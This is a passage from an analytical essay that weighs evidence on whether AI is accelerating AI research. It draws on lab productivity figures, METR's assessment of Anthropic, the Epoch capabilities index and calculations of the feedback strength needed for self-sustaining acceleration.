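The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, generated training data, basic research and models the companies never released. The estimates are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The table also measures spending rather than FLOPs. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because they crash, need debugging or leave machines idle between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOPs than of spending.

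Because of that inefficiency, better software can save more in experiments than in final runs, which engineers already optimize carefully. But the spending doesn't measure how long researchers wait. A 90-day run on 40% of a laboratory's chips uses only about 10% of its compute for the year. Researchers can run smaller experiments on the other 60% of the chips, and only researchers whose next decision depends on the finished model have to wait the full 90 days.

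## Whether faster experiments have quickened AI development so far

If faster experiments have begun to speed up AI development, researchers should be finishing more experiments per month, and AI systems should be improving at a rising rate even if compute and staff grow no faster than before. Laboratories buy more chips and hire more people every year, which should produce steady progress even without a feedback loop.

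A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, so a rise in the number of experiments doesn't prove that each one got shorter.

### The laboratories' own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on their own research, OpenAI mainly in *Research acceleration* (2026). The companies or their employees supplied every figure in this table:

| Measure | Company | Change | What it bears on |
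|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments per active experimenter | OpenAI | In August 2026, the highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Partly run time |
| Agents' working time per human workday | OpenAI | Under 1 workday before June 2026, 3.1 by mid-August | Labor |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Who directs the work |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8-fold between 2024 and spring 2026 | Coding |
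| How often Claude makes better research decisions than people | Anthropic | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Judgment |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity with AI | Anthropic | About 6-fold with Mythos 5, 12-fold with a newer internal model | All of an employee's work |

Only the number of experiments is relevant to run time, and its rise could come entirely from running more experiments at once, because OpenAI notes that its compute has also grown significantly since 2025. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup of training code did reduce run time, but only for a small test program.

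OpenAI employees also say that agents are very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall. Getting a crashed run going again in ten minutes instead of a day shortens the research cycle, but measurements of training speed don't include this saving.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for GPUs, so software that finished each experiment sooner would have let them run more.

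OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Compute may also become a tighter limit.

Anthropic's 26% measures who directs the research, not how quickly it gets done, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. The figure for merged code also needs interpretation. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times as much code implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. He notes that others at METR disagree.

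### A steady capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score. Since 2024 the best score has risen by a steady 14 to 16 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. If faster experiments were speeding up the whole field, the yearly gain should have kept growing.

The jump in 2024 is poor evidence for the loop. Epoch AI links it to the arrival of reasoning models and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst says the jump came at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much. He suspects laboratories were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which can speed up progress only for a while.

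In spring 2026, Todd looked at benchmarks, revenue and productivity together in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

The index may show an acceleration late, though. A better experiment helps only the models that developers train afterwards, and the public sees those models later still. Suppose progress inside a company doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, and its public models trail its internal ones by six months. After a year, the internal models have gained 30 points but the public ones only 22.5, because the public models improved at the old pace for the first six months.

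That delay can hide only part of a doubling. If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025, the rise would still have been visible by October 2026, even with a six-month lag.

### Faster progress inside Anthropic

METR has since looked at unreleased models in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal benchmark results, compute and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

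The main result is METR's estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

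On these figures, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is compatible with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, which found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. The estimates have gradually risen, though. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists them as at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card, about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model, and 1.9 times once METR included the newest internal models. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

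The 1.9 figure depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. This lower figure fits the steady public index better. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its competitors, which would speed up its own progress without making the frontier advance faster.

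Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that revealing what drives the speedup could show other companies how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much".

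Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, describes sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They object to the lack of data, or argue that the gains seem to be driven by spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capabilities. METR's finding only partly answers the argument about compute, because training is one part of that spending and chips for experiments also speed up research.

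METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Of its findings, this is the most relevant to whether waiting for experiments slows research, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The employees' own estimates allow a rough check. If AI makes people 12 times as productive at part of the research cycle and the whole cycle becomes 1.9 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that this part took a little over half of the original time. AI would have barely sped up the rest, which could be waiting for experiments but also human decisions. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

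Anthropic expects the trend to continue. A few days before METR's report, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

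AI can speed up research without setting off an acceleration that keeps itself going. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They follow a gain around the loop:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. Judging by how the Epoch index rises with training compute, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
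2. More capable AI increases research effort. The size of this effect, e per index point, is the big unknown.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms. Efficiency and effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research, ln 3 / ln 3, is 1.

The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% gain comes back as more than another 1%:

1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15

Each additional index point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

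Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. At that time, researchers had no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%.

At 9%, the product is about 0.56, so a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on. The feedback shrinks at each step until it dies out, bringing the total gain to 2.3%, more than double the effect of the original discovery.

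Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and labor is only one input to research. If labor has a weight of one third, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate of research spending implies, quadrupling its productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The feedback would then have to be about five times as strong.

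In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam similarly estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should bring a smaller speedup than the last, and that further acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no acceleration in the data, but he wrote in September, before METR's report.

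The feedback is probably getting stronger, because 9% is an average over more than a year and recent models seem to help researchers more than earlier ones did. Anthropic's employees reported that the newer internal model raised their productivity by twice as much as Mythos 5 did. If that doubling were real and applied to all research effort, the loop would have passed the threshold as long as the newer model scores less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. If labor has a weight of one third, the limit is 1.5 points.

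The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that differ widely. Here is what the calculation gives for other rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, if research effort still grows threefold a year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Value of e needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.15 |
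| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 |

If the gain were tenfold each year, the fourfold productivity figure would already be enough. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The same numbers account for the public index's steady rise. Each year, a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points and four- to fivefold growth in training compute adds 9 to 10. Together, these slightly exceed the index's actual yearly rise, so its pace since 2024 can be explained without any strengthening feedback.

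Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possible "growth spurt", in which feedback is strong for a while and then fades. AI probably helps most with work that is easy to check, such as writing faster kernels, and least with designing new models. The parts of training that AI doesn't improve then limit the total gain, as Amdahl's law predicts. AI might also become much better at optimizing algorithms without improving as much at other work. METR's doubling also applies to well-specified tasks.

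None of these calculations includes the length of an experiment. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers can no longer shorten each round of the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the length of a development cycle as one of the measurements that would help distinguish self-amplifying feedback from fast progress with other causes. In its model, feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, so a steady index cannot rule out such feedback.

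Cunningham and colleagues ask AI labs to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Regularly timing a fixed set of experiments on the same chips, as the speedrun does for one small model, would show how much of any acceleration comes from shorter runs.
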